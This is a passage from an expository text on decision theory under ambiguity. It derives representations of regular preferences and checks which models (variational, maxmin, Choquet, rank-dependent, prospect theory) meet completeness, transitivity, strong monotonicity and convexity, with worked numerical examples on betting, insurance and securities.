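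The third property implies that G(t, p) is never below t. One can picture a cautious person who calculates an act's expected utility under every prior, raises it when the prior seems implausible, and values the act at the lowest result. An implausible prior seldom determines the value, because the increase is so large. In maxmin expected utility, the increase is zero for priors in the person's set and infinite for all others. Variational preferences allow intermediate cases by adding a term c(p) that depends on the prior but not on the act.

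For acts that pay money, a similar formula follows from the four conditions and continuity alone. Let G(t, p) be the highest value of V attainable among acts whose expected payoff under p is at most t, or infinity if there is no limit. Then

V(a) = min over p of G(E_p a, p),

where E_p a is now an expected amount of money. The proof has four steps:

1. Under any prior p, the act a is itself one of the acts whose expected payoff is at most E_p a. So G(E_p a, p) is at least V(a) for every p.
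2. The acts strictly better than a form a convex set, because V is quasi-concave, and an open set, because V is continuous. The set does not contain a. Some straight line through a (a plane, if there are three states) therefore has all the better acts strictly on one side. In other words, there is a weight for each state such that every better act has a higher weighted sum of payoffs than a.
3. No weight is negative. If one were, adding a large amount in that state and a little in every other would improve the act but lower the weighted sum. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights form a prior p.
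4. Every act better than a thus has a higher expected payoff than a under this p. None of the acts with an expected payoff of at most E_p a is better than a, so G(E_p a, p) equals V(a).

In consumer theory, this G is called the indirect utility function. Each probability is treated as the price of a dollar in that state, t is the budget, and G(t, p) is the highest utility the person can reach with that budget.

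### A worked case

Suppose that payoffs are positive and V(a) = √(a₀a₁), where a₀ is the payoff in the first state and a₁ the payoff in the second. To find G, look for the act b that maximizes √(b₀b₁) while keeping p₀b₀ + p₁b₁ at or below t. When two positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal. The best act therefore has p₀b₀ = p₁b₁ = t/2, so that b₀ = t/(2p₀) and b₁ = t/(2p₁), which gives

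G(t, p) = t / (2√(p₀p₁)).

For the act (2, 8), V is √16 = 4. The table applies the formula under four priors:

| p₀ | Expected payoff of (2, 8) | Best act with that expected payoff | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8 | (17, 4.25) | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | (2, 8) | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | (1.44, 13) | 4.33 |

The lowest figure is 4, as it should be. To check this for every act, let r = √(p₀/p₁). Then

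G(E_p a, p) = (p₀a₀ + p₁a₁) / (2√(p₀p₁)) = ½(r·a₀ + a₁/r).

The product of r·a₀ and a₁/r is a₀a₁ whatever r is, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Each then equals √(a₀a₁), and so does half their sum. They are equal when p₀/p₁ = a₁/a₀, which means p₀ = a₁/(a₀ + a₁), or 0.8 for the act (2, 8).

The logarithm of V is ½ ln a₀ + ½ ln a₁, so this person is an SEU maximizer with logarithmic utility who thinks the two states equally likely. The odds of 0.8 to 0.2 arise because, with logarithmic utility, an extra dollar matters four times as much to someone with 2 as to someone with 8, so they don't show that the person takes a probability of 0.8 seriously. In the 2011 representation, with u as the logarithm, the mark-up is zero for the prior (½, ½) and infinite for every other. The money version has no u, so G has to account for dislike of risk as well as dislike of ambiguity. Interpreting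 G as describing a cautious person who weighs priors therefore depends on the extra assumptions about lotteries.

### Supporting beliefs

The prior found in the second and third steps of the proof gives the slope of a line that touches the indifference curve at a, with every better act on one side. A prior p is a supporting belief at a if every act at least as good as a has an expected payoff under p at least as high as a's. Rigotti and colleagues call such priors subjective beliefs, and Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, who make weaker assumptions about preferences, call them supporting probabilities. If, for each state, a ticket that pays $1 in that state costs p's probability of the state in dollars, a person who holds a has no wish to trade.

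At a risky act, supporting beliefs depend on both probability and the marginal utility of money. For an SEU maximizer who assigns the two states probabilities p₀ and p₁ and holds (x, y), the supporting odds are p₀u′(x) to p₁u′(y), where u′ is marginal utility, the utility of an extra dollar. At a sure payoff, x equals y, so the marginal utilities cancel and the odds are p₀ to p₁. The person with logarithmic utility thus has a supporting belief of 0.8 at (2, 8) but 0.5 at any sure payoff.

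Someone who dislikes ambiguity may have many supporting beliefs at a sure payoff. For example, suppose the maxmin person who puts the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 has a sure $50. They will buy a small bet that pays $1 on red only if it costs less than 40 cents, and will sell one only for more than 60 cents. At prices in between they do neither, so every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 is a supporting belief. The indifference curve has a kink at the sure payoff, so lines of many slopes can touch it there without crossing it.

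Rigotti and colleagues relate their results to the formulas in common use. If the utility of money is smooth and concave, the supporting beliefs at a sure payoff are as follows:

| Model | Supporting beliefs at a sure payoff |
|---|---|
| SEU | the person's prior |
| Maxmin expected utility | every prior in the set |
| Choquet expected utility with Schmeidler's condition | every prior that gives each event at least its weight |
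| Variational preferences | every prior with a cost of zero |
| Multiplier preferences (variational, with a cost that grows with distance from a reference prior) | the reference prior |
| Smooth ambiguity (the person puts weights on several priors and dislikes variation in expected utility across them) | the weighted average of the priors |

In each case, these are the priors p for which G(t, p) = t when V is measured in sure payoffs. The smooth ambiguity model has only one such prior because the expected utility of an act close to a sure payoff hardly varies across priors, so aversion to that variation has almost no effect.

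### When do people bet?

Suppose that a group's total payoff is the same in every state, so that everyone could have a sure payoff at once. Rigotti and colleagues show that full insurance is efficient if and only if the members of the group share a supporting belief. As Ghirardato and Siniscalchi restate the theorem, everyone's preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and strictly monotone. They must also be strictly convex, so that a mixture of two different acts is strictly better than the worse one. Finally, each person must have the same supporting beliefs at every positive sure payoff. The following statements are then equivalent:

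- Some efficient division gives everyone a positive sure payoff.
- Every efficient division insures everyone fully.
- Every division that insures everyone fully is efficient.
- At least one belief supports everyone's sure payoffs.

For example, suppose that Ana and Ben each have a sure 100 and follow maxmin expected utility with u(x) = √x. Ana puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.4, and Ben puts it between 0.6 and 0.7. They can make a bet in which Ana pays Ben 10 if it rains and Ben pays Ana 10 if it does not. Ana's lowest expected utility with the bet is 0.4√90 + 0.6√110 ≈ 10.09, which is higher than the √100 = 10 she gets without it. Ben's is the same, so both accept.

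Now let Ana's range be 0.3 to 0.55 and Ben's 0.45 to 0.7. The same bet is worth only 9.94 to each of them, so both refuse it. They would not both accept any other bet either. A chance of 0.5 lies in both ranges, and at that chance one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss. At least one of them therefore expects no gain, and that person refuses the bet because they dislike risk.

If two people share no supporting belief, some bet has a positive expected payoff under all of one person's supporting beliefs and a negative one under all of the other's. If the stakes are small enough, both gain when the first person takes the bet and the second takes the other side.

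Under SEU, each person has only one supporting belief, so any disagreement about probabilities is a reason to bet. People in real economies bet much less than this implies. Models with sets of priors can explain this, since two people's sets can differ and still have a prior in common. The smooth ambiguity and multiplier models cannot, because in them each person again has a single supporting belief at a sure payoff.

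The theorem requires preferences to be strictly convex. If Ana and Ben cared only about expected payoffs and both thought rain as likely as not, their preferences would be convex but not strictly so, and every risky division would be efficient along with full insurance. The theorem also requires supporting beliefs to stay the same at every sure payoff, which can fail when the usefulness of money depends on the state. Someone who thinks rain as likely as not, and has utility √x if it rains and ln x if it does not, has a supporting belief in rain of ½ at a sure 4 but ⅔ at a sure 16. Whether this person shares a belief with a neighbour therefore depends on how rich they are. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi can drop this requirement by requiring a shared belief at each full-insurance division separately.

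*Financial Complexity and Trade* (Galanis, 2018) gives a related result that covers other starting points. A division with positive payoffs is efficient exactly when people share a supporting belief at the acts they hold. Suppose the two farmers with harvests of (14, 26) and (26, 14) both value acts at √(a₀a₁). Their supporting beliefs give the first state probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so they can gain by trading. The result also applies when the total harvest varies. If it is 20 in a bad year and 40 in a good one, the farmers might hold (5, 10) and (15, 30). Both supporting beliefs then give the bad year a probability of ⅔, so the division is efficient, although neither farmer has full insurance.

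With three or more states, people have to share a whole probability distribution, not just agree about each state separately. In an example from Galanis, two investors each hold (5, 5, 5) and rank acts by their lowest expected payoff. The first investor's priors are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and all weighted averages of these. The second's are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and all weighted averages of these.

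| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investor's range | 0.2–0.3 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Second investor's range | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.3 |

The ranges overlap in every column, so no bet on a single state appeals to both investors. But no distribution belongs to both sets, so a trade across several states can benefit both. If the first investor gives up 3.2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 3 in return for 2.5 in state 2, their lowest expected payoffs rise to 5.16 and 5.11. Investors who cannot work out such a combined trade will not trade. With smooth preferences, investors who could gain from a combined trade could also gain from a bet on a single state, because two different distributions always assign different probabilities to some state.

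Economists usually regard a trade that everyone prefers as an improvement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, find this view less convincing when the trade rests on incompatible beliefs, because at least one party may be mistaken. For a trade to count as an improvement, they also require that a single belief could justify it for everyone. Ana and Ben's bet fails this test because, under any one probability of rain, at least one of them is worse off. Pooling the two farmers' harvests passes, since the belief that the states are equally likely justifies it for both.

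## Which non-expected-utility models satisfy the conditions

Most models of choice under uncertainty assign each act a number V(a) and rank acts by it, which makes preferences complete and transitive. That leaves strong monotonicity and convexity to check. Preferences are convex if V is concave, because the value of a mixture of two acts is then at least the weighted average of their values, and so at least the smaller of the two.

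### Variational preferences

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced variational preferences in 2006. The person values an act a at

V(a) = min over p of { E_p u(a) + c(p) }.

The function c assigns larger values to less plausible priors. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) allows c(p) to take any value from zero to infinity and requires it to be zero for at least one prior. It also requires c to be convex and to satisfy a mild continuity condition, which ensures that some prior attains the minimum.

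Whitmeyer proves that these preferences are regular if u is strictly increasing and concave. For strong monotonicity, suppose that a ≫ b, and let p be a prior that attains the minimum for a. Then

V(a) = E_p u(a) + c(p) > E_p u(b) + c(p) ≥ V(b).

The first inequality holds because a yields more utility than b in every state. The second holds because V(b) is the lowest total for b over all priors, including p.

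For convexity, let m be the mixture λa + (1 − λ)b, and let p now be a prior that attains the minimum for m. Since u is concave, the utility of m in each state is at least the weighted average of the utilities of a and b. Therefore

V(m) = E_p u(m) + c(p) ≥ λ[E_p u(a) + c(p)] + (1 − λ)[E_p u(b) + c(p)] ≥ λV(a) + (1 − λ)V(b).

The last step again holds because V(a) and V(b) are the lowest totals for a and b. So V is concave, and preferences are convex. The argument does not depend on the shape of c.

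For example, take two states and u(x) = x, and let c(p) = 10(p − ½)², where p is the probability of the state with the lower payoff. Let d be the difference between the payoffs. If d is at most 10, the expected payoff plus c(p) is lowest at p = ½ + d/20, and the act is worth its average payoff minus d²/40. If d is more than 10, the minimum is at p = 1, and the act is worth its lower payoff plus 2.5.

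For gaps of up to 10, the variational formula equals the mean minus a tenth of the variance. For larger gaps, the mean–variance rule is not monotone. It scores (1, 31) at 16 − 22.5 = −6.5 and so ranks it below a sure 0, while the variational formula values it at 3.5.

### Maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which c is zero for the priors in a set C and infinite for all others. Whitmeyer allows only finite costs, but the proof also works with infinite ones, because a prior that attains the minimum always has a finite cost. If utility is bounded, finite costs are enough. For example, if utilities run from 0 to 100, a cost of 100 outside C has the same effect as an infinite one, because every prior outside C then gives a total of at least 100 and no prior in C gives more than that.

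If C contains every prior, the person ranks acts by their lowest payoff. This preference is regular, but the person is indifferent between (1, 1) and (1, 5), so the preference fails strict monotonicity.

Maxmin preferences with a closed set C are strictly monotone exactly when every prior in C gives every state a positive probability. If a prior gives some state zero probability, raising a sure payoff in that state alone leaves the lowest expected utility unchanged. If every prior gives every state a positive probability, raising the payoff in any state raises expected utility under every prior, and so raises the lowest. For example, with linear utility and two states whose probabilities each range from 0.4 to 0.6, (1, 5) is worth 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6, and (1, 1) is worth 1.

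Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues list the axioms behind expected utility, maxmin and variational preferences in the Anscombe–Aumann setting. The three models differ in how much of the independence axiom they keep. Suppose a person mixes each of two acts with the same sure payoff. Under maxmin, neither the size of the sure payoff nor its weight in the mixture can change how the acts rank. Under variational preferences, the weight can change the ranking but the size can't.

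For example, under the quadratic cost above, the act (0, 10) is worth 2.5, so the person prefers a sure 3. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 gives (0, 5) and a sure 1.5. But (0, 5) is worth 2.5 − 0.625 = 1.875, so the person now prefers the uncertain act. The choice reverses because the worst prior is less extreme when the stakes are smaller. A maxmin person with linear utility would never reverse their choice this way, because halving every payoff halves the value of every act.

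### Multiplier preferences

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences for people who have one prior q but worry that it may be somewhat wrong. The cost of another prior p is

c(p) = θ · Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ),

where θ is a positive number. The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from it. This is a variational preference, so with concave u it is regular. Whitmeyer's version allows other measures of distance between priors.

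With relative entropy, the minimum, and so the value of the act, is −θ ln Z, where Z = Σ qₛ e^(−uₛ/θ) and uₛ is the act's utility in state s. To derive this, let p* be the prior with pₛ* = qₛ e^(−uₛ/θ)/Z. For any prior p, expected utility plus θ times the relative entropy of p with respect to q equals −θ ln Z plus θ times the relative entropy of p with respect to p*. The last term is never negative and is zero when p = p*, so p* gives the minimum. With linear utility, θ = 10 and two equally likely states, the act (0, 10) is worth about 3.80, and p* gives the bad state a probability of about 0.73.

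Ranking acts by −θ ln Z is the same as ranking them by −Z, their expected utility under q when the utility of x is −e^(−u(x)/θ). So over money acts, someone with multiplier preferences behaves like an SEU maximizer. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, use the case of linear u to show that an observer may be unable to tell attitudes to risk from attitudes to ambiguity. The same choices could come from someone who is neutral towards risk but doubts q, or from someone who trusts q but dislikes risk. An observer can distinguish the two by their choices among bets with known odds.

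Cerreia-Vioglio studies a combination of the multiplier and maxmin models, in which the person ignores any prior whose relative entropy exceeds a fixed limit. This is equivalent to making the penalty infinite for those priors, so the proof of regularity still applies.

### Smooth ambiguity preferences

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model in 2005 in which the person doesn't concentrate on the worst prior. They give each prior μᵢ a weight πᵢ and value an act at

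V(a) = Σ πᵢ · φ(E_μᵢ u(a)),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, this is SEU with the weighted average of the priors. If φ is concave, the person dislikes acts whose expected utility varies a lot from prior to prior.

Following Whitmeyer, suppose u and φ are strictly increasing and concave. If a ≫ b, then a has the higher expected utility under every prior. Since φ is strictly increasing, every term in the sum is higher for a, so V(a) > V(b).

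Convexity takes three steps:

1. Since u is concave, the expected utility of the mixture m under each prior is at least λE_μᵢ u(a) + (1 − λ)E_μᵢ u(b).
2. Since φ is increasing and concave, φ of the mixture's expected utility is at least λφ(E_μᵢ u(a)) + (1 − λ)φ(E_μᵢ u(b)).
3. Averaging over the priors gives V(m) ≥ λV(a) + (1 − λ)V(b), so V is concave.

Convexity can fail if φ is not concave. Suppose u(x) = x, φ(t) = t², and the person gives equal weight to two priors, one that assigns probability 1 to the first state and another that assigns probability 1 to the second. Then (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have value 50, but their average, (5, 5), has value 25.

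Machina and Siniscalchi show how the model produces Ellsberg's choices when 30 balls are red and the other 60 are blue or green. Suppose the person gives equal weight to "all 60 are blue" and "all 60 are green", with u(100) = 1, u(0) = 0 and φ(t) = √t. The table shows the value of a $100 bet under this model and under a Choquet model that Machina and Siniscalchi also use.

| Bet | Smooth ambiguity | Choquet |
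|---|---|---|
| Red | √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 | 1/3 |
| Blue | ½√(2/3) + ½√0 ≈ 0.408 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | ½√(1/3) + ½√1 ≈ 0.789 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 | 2/3 |

In both models, the person prefers red to blue, and "blue or green" to "red or green".

### Choquet expected utility

The Choquet model replaces probabilities with a capacity v, whose weights never fall as an event grows but need not be additive. Multiplying each utility by the weight of its state and summing the results can therefore value an act above its highest utility. In an example from Machina and Siniscalchi, each of three states has a weight of ½, so the act (7, 8, 9) would be worth 3.5 + 4 + 4.5 = 12, more than a sure 10.

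The Choquet formula avoids this by starting with the lowest utility and adding the increases one at a time. If the utilities in order are u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the act is worth

V(a) = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁)·v(at least u₂) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)·v(at least uₙ),

where "at least u₂" is the event that the act yields a utility of u₂ or more. In the example, 7 is certain, the next unit has the weight of a pair of states and the last unit has a weight of ½. Since the weight of a pair is between ½ and 1, the act is worth between 8 and 8.5.

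Strong monotonicity holds for every capacity and every strictly increasing u. Suppose a ≫ b, and let ε be the smallest utility gain from b to a in any state. Adding ε to b's utility in every state raises u₁ by ε and leaves the other terms unchanged, so it raises the value by ε. Any further gains can only enlarge the events on which utility is at least a given level, so they never lower the value. Hence V(a) ≥ V(b) + ε.

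According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, convexity holds exactly when u is concave and v is convex. Convexity of v means that v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B), the inequality behind Schmeidler's condition. The result assumes that some event has a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, u need not be concave. For example, ranking acts by their lowest payoff amounts to giving every uncertain event a weight of zero, and this ranking is convex for any increasing u.

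Schmeidler showed that when v is convex, the Choquet value equals the lowest expected utility over all priors that give each event at least its weight under v. If u is also concave, the proof for variational preferences applies, so the two restrictions are enough to make preferences regular. The Choquet column in the table comes from a convex capacity and corresponds to maxmin expected utility where the probability of red is 1/3 and that of blue ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

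Convexity requires both a concave u and a convex capacity v, and more of one cannot make up for the lack of the other. Among acts that rank the states in the same order, the formula uses the same weights, so the person behaves like an SEU maximizer and needs a concave u to satisfy convexity. For small stakes, u is nearly linear, so convexity depends on v, as in the earlier comparison of (51, 49) and (49, 51) with a sure 50.

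### Rank-dependent utility

John Quiggin's rank-dependent model of 1982 applies when the person knows the probabilities but weights them nonlinearly. It uses the Choquet formula with v(A) = f(P(A)), where P is the probability and f is a strictly increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. If f(p) = p², for example, a 50% chance of doing better than the worst outcome has a weight of only ¼.

This f, with u(x) = √x, produces Allais's choices. With payoffs in millions, the sure million has value 1. The option with an 89% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million has value 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (√5 − 1) ≈ 0.992, so the person takes the sure million. In the second choice, an 11% chance of 1 million has value 0.012 and a 10% chance of 5 million has value 0.022, so the person takes the chance of 5 million.

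Strong monotonicity carries over from the Choquet model. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* credits Quiggin with showing that convexity holds exactly when u is concave and f is convex. Under the same conditions, the person dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average payoff unchanged. So in this model, disliking all such increases implies convexity, unlike in Dekel's example of a person who cares about both expected utility and expected payoff.

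A weaker dislike of risk does not guarantee convexity. Suppose utility is linear, there are four equally likely states, and f(p) is never above p, with f(¼) = 0.2 and f(½) = 0.25. No act is worth more than its expected payoff, so the person never prefers an uncertain act to receiving its expected payoff for sure. A $100 bet on state 1 and a $100 bet on state 2 are each worth $20, but their average, which pays $50 in either of those states, is worth only $12.50.

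Laeven and Stadje (2024) note in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that experiments often find that f is shaped like an inverted S. A person with such a function gives small chances of the best payoffs more weight than their probability. If f(0.1) = 0.2 and utility is linear, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $20 to that person, which violates convexity in the earlier example, where ten such bets average to a sure $10. So the rank-dependent model can be regular, but the versions that best fit people's choices often are not.

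Laeven and Stadje combine the model with variational preferences. In their theory, the person calculates a rank-dependent value for the lottery in each state, then applies the variational formula to those values. If u is concave and f is convex, each value is a concave function of payoffs, and the proofs above extend to the combined model.

Van Oosten and Wang study a Choquet version in which a person gives each event A a weight ν(A), equal to the known chance they would find just as attractive to bet on, and then distorts that weight with a function g. Convexity requires u to be concave and the weights g(ν(A)) to form a convex capacity. A person can meet these requirements while liking ambiguity. In one case of their construction, utility is linear, g(p) = p², and a $100 bet on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix is as attractive as a known 71% chance of $100. The bet is worth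 0.71² × $100 ≈ $50, while a known 50% chance of $100 is worth $25. The person's preferences are still convex because a strong dislike of risk offsets their liking for ambiguity.

### Averaging the worst and the best payoff

A person may want to take account of both the worst and the best that can happen, and value an act at

V(a) = α × (lowest payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest payoff),

with α between 0 and 1. If every payoff rises, so do the lowest and the highest, and the rule is therefore strongly monotone.

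With two states, the rule is convex if α is at least ½. The person then behaves as if the worse state, whichever it is, had probability α. This is the same as maxmin expected utility with each state's probability ranging from 1 − α to α.

With three states, convexity fails for every α below 1. The acts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are each worth 1 − α, but their average, (½, ½, 0), is worth only half as much because its best payoff is halved and its worst is still 0. The person therefore prefers either original act to the mixture, even with α = 0.9, when no act is worth more than the simple average of its three payoffs. In Choquet terms, every event that is neither impossible nor certain has the same weight, 1 − α. The weights of two disjoint events of this kind add up to 2(1 − α), but their union has a weight of only 1 − α if it leaves out a state.

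The more general α-maxmin rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities over a set of priors, and it can be convex even with three states. In the urn with 30 red balls, if the chance of blue ranges from 0 to ⅔ and α = ⅔, the person acts as if the chance of blue were 2/9 when blue pays more than green and 4/9 when it pays less. This is the same as maxmin with chances of blue from 2/9 to 4/9, which is regular if u is concave. Machina and Siniscalchi use this urn to warn that α does not by itself measure dislike of ambiguity, since changing the set of priors can have the same effect as changing α.

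### Prospect theory

In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their current wealth. As *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory (2026)* sets out, utility is concave for gains and convex for losses. The cumulative version of 1992 uses the rank-dependent method separately on each side, with one weighting function for gains, w⁺, and another for losses, w⁻:

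- The weight of a gain is w⁺(chance of gaining at least that much) minus w⁺(chance of gaining more).
- The weight of a loss is w⁻(chance of losing at least that much) minus w⁻(chance of losing more).

In cumulative prospect theory, the value of an act is the weighted sum of the utilities of its payoffs. The theory is strongly monotone when every state has a positive probability and the utility function and the weighting functions for gains and losses are all strictly increasing. If every payoff rises, the chance of gaining more than any given amount cannot fall, and the chance of losing more than any given amount cannot rise, so the act's value cannot fall. The value strictly increases because the lowest payoff also rises.

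Convexity fails because of how people treat losses. Suppose there are two equally likely states, utility is u(x) = √x for gains and u(−x) = −2√x for losses, and both weighting functions assign a weight of ½ to a 50% chance.

| Acts | Value of each | Value of their average |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) and (0, 100) | 5 | 7.1 |
| (−100, 0) and (0, −100) | −10 | −14.1 |

The person prefers a sure gain of 50 to either of the first two acts, but would rather risk losing 100 than lose 50 for sure. Convexity can also fail because the weighting function exaggerates small chances of large gains, as in the rank-dependent model. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* notes that investors who follow cumulative prospect theory do not hold well-diversified portfolios, mainly because of framing and the shape of utility for losses.

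The original 1979 version of prospect theory applies a weighting function π to the probability of each payoff separately, which can violate strong monotonicity. Suppose that utility is linear for gains, π(0.05) = 0.08 and π(0.10) = 0.12. Two 5% chances weighted separately then have a total weight of 0.16, compared with 0.12 for a single 10% chance.

| Act | State 1 (5%) | State 2 (5%) | State 3 (90%) |
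|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| b | 99 | 98 | 0 |

Act b is worth 0.08 × 99 + 0.08 × 98 = 15.76. Act a is worth at most 0.12 × 100 + 1 = 13, because the payoff of 1 cannot add more than 1. The person therefore prefers b, although a pays more in every state. Under the cumulative version, with the same numbers for w⁺, the payoff of 98 has a weight of 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, so b is worth 11.84 and a is worth 12.88.

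Kahneman and Tversky tried to prevent such choices in the original theory by assuming that people discard an option when they notice that another dominates it. This restores strong monotonicity but violates transitivity. Under the theory, a person prefers b to a sure 14 and a sure 14 to a, but prefers a to b after noticing that a dominates b.

### The models side by side

The table assumes that u is strictly increasing. "Regular" versions have the restrictions on u, φ, v or f described above.

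| Model | Complete | Transitive | Strongly monotone | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEU, concave u | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maxmin, concave u | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variational and multiplier, concave u | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smooth ambiguity, concave u and φ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Choquet, concave u and convex v | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank-dependent, concave u and convex f | yes | yes | yes | yes |
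| Rank-dependent, inverted-S f | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Worst–best average, three or more states, α < 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cumulative prospect theory | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Original prospect theory, without discarding | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bewley, several priors, concave u | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret with squared differences, three states | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mean minus variance | yes | yes | no | yes |
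| Highest payoff | yes | yes | yes | no |

No condition follows from the other three. Bewley's rule violates only completeness, the regret rule violates only transitivity, mean minus variance violates only strong monotonicity, and the highest-payoff rule violates only convexity.

The regret rule needs three states to produce a cycle, but even with two states the other conditions do not imply transitivity. Suppose a person weakly prefers a to b unless b pays more in every state. This preference is complete, because two acts cannot each pay more than the other in every state, and it is strongly monotone by definition. It is also convex, because if b pays no more than a in some state, it pays no more than a mixture of a and b in that state. It is not transitive, because the person weakly prefers (0, 1) to (5, 0) and (5, 0) to (1, 2), but strictly prefers (1, 2) to (0, 1), which pays less in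 both states.

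## How choices respond when payoffs change

Someone who prefers full insurance to half cover may change their mind when the premium or the possible loss changes. An observer who knew the person's probabilities and utility function could calculate the new choice. Whitmeyer considers an observer who knows neither, and asks which changes to the payoffs of a safer act a and a riskier act b can never move a person from a to b.

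Pease and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Playing It Safe*, call a safer than b if an SEU maximizer who prefers a to b never switches to preferring b when they become more risk-averse, whatever probabilities they assign to the states. They prove that one can check this from the payoffs alone. For any state in which a pays more and any state in which b pays more, a's payoffs in those two states must lie within the range of b's. For example, (4, 6) is safer than (2, 10) because 4 and 6 both lie between 2 and 10.

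The acts after the change are a′ and b′. Whitmeyer considers only changes that preserve the order of payoffs. If one act's payoff in a state was at least as high as the other's, it still is, and each act's payoff is still at least as high in the high state as in the low one.

### A condition for regular preferences

Nobody with regular preferences moves from a to b if two things are true:

- b′ is the same as b, or b strictly dominates some mixture of a and b′.
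- a′ is the same as a, or a′ strictly dominates some mixture of a and b′.

The proof uses all four conditions. Suppose that a ≽ b, and that b strictly dominates m and a′ strictly dominates n, where m and n are two mixtures of a and b′.

1. Imagine that b′ were at least as good as a. By convexity, m would then be at least as good as a.
2. By strong monotonicity, b is better than m.
3. By transitivity, b would be better than a, which contradicts a ≽ b. So b′ is not at least as good as a.
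4. By completeness, a is therefore better than b′.
5. By convexity, n is at least as good as b′. By strong monotonicity, a′ is better than n, and so by transitivity a′ is better than b′.

If b has not changed, the person already finds a at least as good as b′, and the proof starts at step 5. If a has not changed, the proof ends at step 4.

Completeness matters only at step 4. Without it, the person might be unable to rank a and b′. Someone who follows Bewley's rule with concave utility avoids this problem, because the result holds for each of their priors.

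For example, let a = (4, 6) and b = (2, 10), and suppose that only b changes, to b′ = (0, 13). b strictly dominates the mixture with weight 0.45 on a and 0.55 on b′, which is (1.8, 9.85). Anyone who prefers a to b therefore also prefers a to b′, even though b′ pays 3 more than b in the high state.

On the plane, the straight line from a through b reaches (0, 14). The condition allows b′ to be any act (0, y) with y below 14, and under continuity y can also equal 14. If (0, 14) were better than a, it would still be better after losing a small enough amount in each state, and b would then strictly dominate a mixture of that reduced act and a. Above 14, the prediction can fail even for people who care only about expected payoffs. For example, someone who gives the high state a probability of 0.33 values a at 4.66, b at 4.64 and (0, 15) at 4.95, and so prefers a to b but (0, 15) to a.

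The prediction also fails without convexity. Suppose an SEU maximizer has utility x² and gives the high state a probability of 0.13.

| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| a = (4, 6) | 18.6 |
| b = (2, 10) | 16.5 |
| b′ = (0, 13) | 22.0 |
| The mixture (1.8, 9.85) | 15.4 |

This person prefers a to b but prefers b′ to a. The proof fails at step 1 because the mixture is worse than both a and b′.

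### Bets and securities

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility has an absurd implication for people who turn down small bets. If a person at every level of wealth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, repeats the exercise for risk-averse SEU maximizers whose probabilities are unknown. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse another bet only if it risks at least as much and offers no better ratio of gain to loss. For example, they must refuse to risk $1,000 for $1,100, but they may risk $1,000 for $1,200. A risk-neutral person who puts the chance of winning at 47% would make all three choices.

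Regular preferences give the same prediction. Refusing is the act (0, 0), and mixing it with the large bet (−1,000, 1,100), with weight 0.9 on refusing, gives the small bet (−100, 110). By convexity, if the large bet were at least as good as refusing, the small bet would be too.

This is only a partial answer to Rabin when the bet depends on a fair coin. Slight pessimism explains why someone might refuse to risk $100 to win $110. But a risk-neutral person who refused to risk $100 to win $200 would have to put their chance of winning at one third or less, which is implausible for a coin toss. Whitmeyer replies that people need not adopt the odds an experimenter gives them.

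Investors face a similar choice when a firm raises money by selling claims on its future cash flow. Each possible cash flow is a state. In the following example, the debt pays the first 40 of cash flow, the equity pays half of the cash flow, and the call option pays any cash flow above 40.

| Cash flow | Debt | Equity | Call option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
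| 100 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The debt and the call option always add up to the whole cash flow, so the equity is an equal mixture of the two. Suppose an investor with regular preferences strictly prefers the debt to the equity. If the call option were at least as good as the debt, then by convexity the equity would also be at least as good as the debt, which contradicts that preference. The investor must therefore strictly prefer the debt to the call option, so by convexity again, the equity is at least as good as the call option.

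An investor who prefers debt to equity therefore also finds equity at least as good as the call option. The reverse does not follow, because an investor may like equity better than either debt or the call option, the two securities it combines. This is why Whitmeyer writes that an observer learns more from a preference for debt over equity than from a preference for equity over the call option.

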